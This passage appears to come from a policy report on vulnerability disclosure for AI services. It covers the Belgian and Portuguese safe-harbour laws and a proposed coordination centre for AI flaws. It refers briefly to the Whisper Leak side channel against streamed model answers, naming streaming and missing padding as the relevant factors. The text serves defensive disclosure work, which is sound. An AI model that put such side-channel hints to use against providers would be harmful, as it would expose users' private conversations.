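Some European countries protect security researchers by law. Belgium has had a legal safe harbour since February 2023. To qualify, researchers must not intend harm, must do no more than is necessary to prove the flaw, and must report it promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's agreement before they publish. The law gives a Belgian researcher firmer protection than the American policy does, but the need for agreement makes it risky to publish at a fixed deadline, as Project Zero does.

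Portugal adopted an exemption in December 2025 that deals more directly with other people's data. Researchers must comply with data protection law, keep whatever they obtain confidential, and delete it within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed. That is a sensible model for tests of shared AI services, but a researcher may not know which country's law applies, because a router can send a prompt to servers in several countries.

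### One report for many providers

McDonald and Bar Or had to contact 28 providers about Whisper Leak, with help from Microsoft's own security team. A lone researcher would have found that much harder. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a shared system for such cases in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It has three parts:

- Finders would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules for testing.
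- AI providers would accept a wide range of flaws, including problems with a model's behaviour, and protect good-faith researchers from legal action.
- A coordination centre would pass a report to every company that the flaw might affect, including companies that build on another's model.

The third part would help most with inference infrastructure. A centre that kept a list of working contacts could have delivered some of the notices that Wiz could not. It could also have warned app developers about Whisper Leak. Piao and colleagues suggest the smaller step of having app makers forward reports to their model providers or disclose which AI services they use.

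One objection is that a flaw sent to dozens of companies is more likely to leak, as PHP2Shell did. A centre for AI flaws would also hold many unpatched flaws at once, making it an attractive target for spies.

The centre could reduce this risk by first sending each company only enough information to find out whether it was affected. It could then give the full method to companies that confirmed they were affected and named someone responsible for the fix. For Whisper Leak, the first message could have asked whether the provider streamed answers and whether it padded them. That question would hint at the attack, but that seems acceptable if many providers would otherwise hear about the flaw no earlier than the public.
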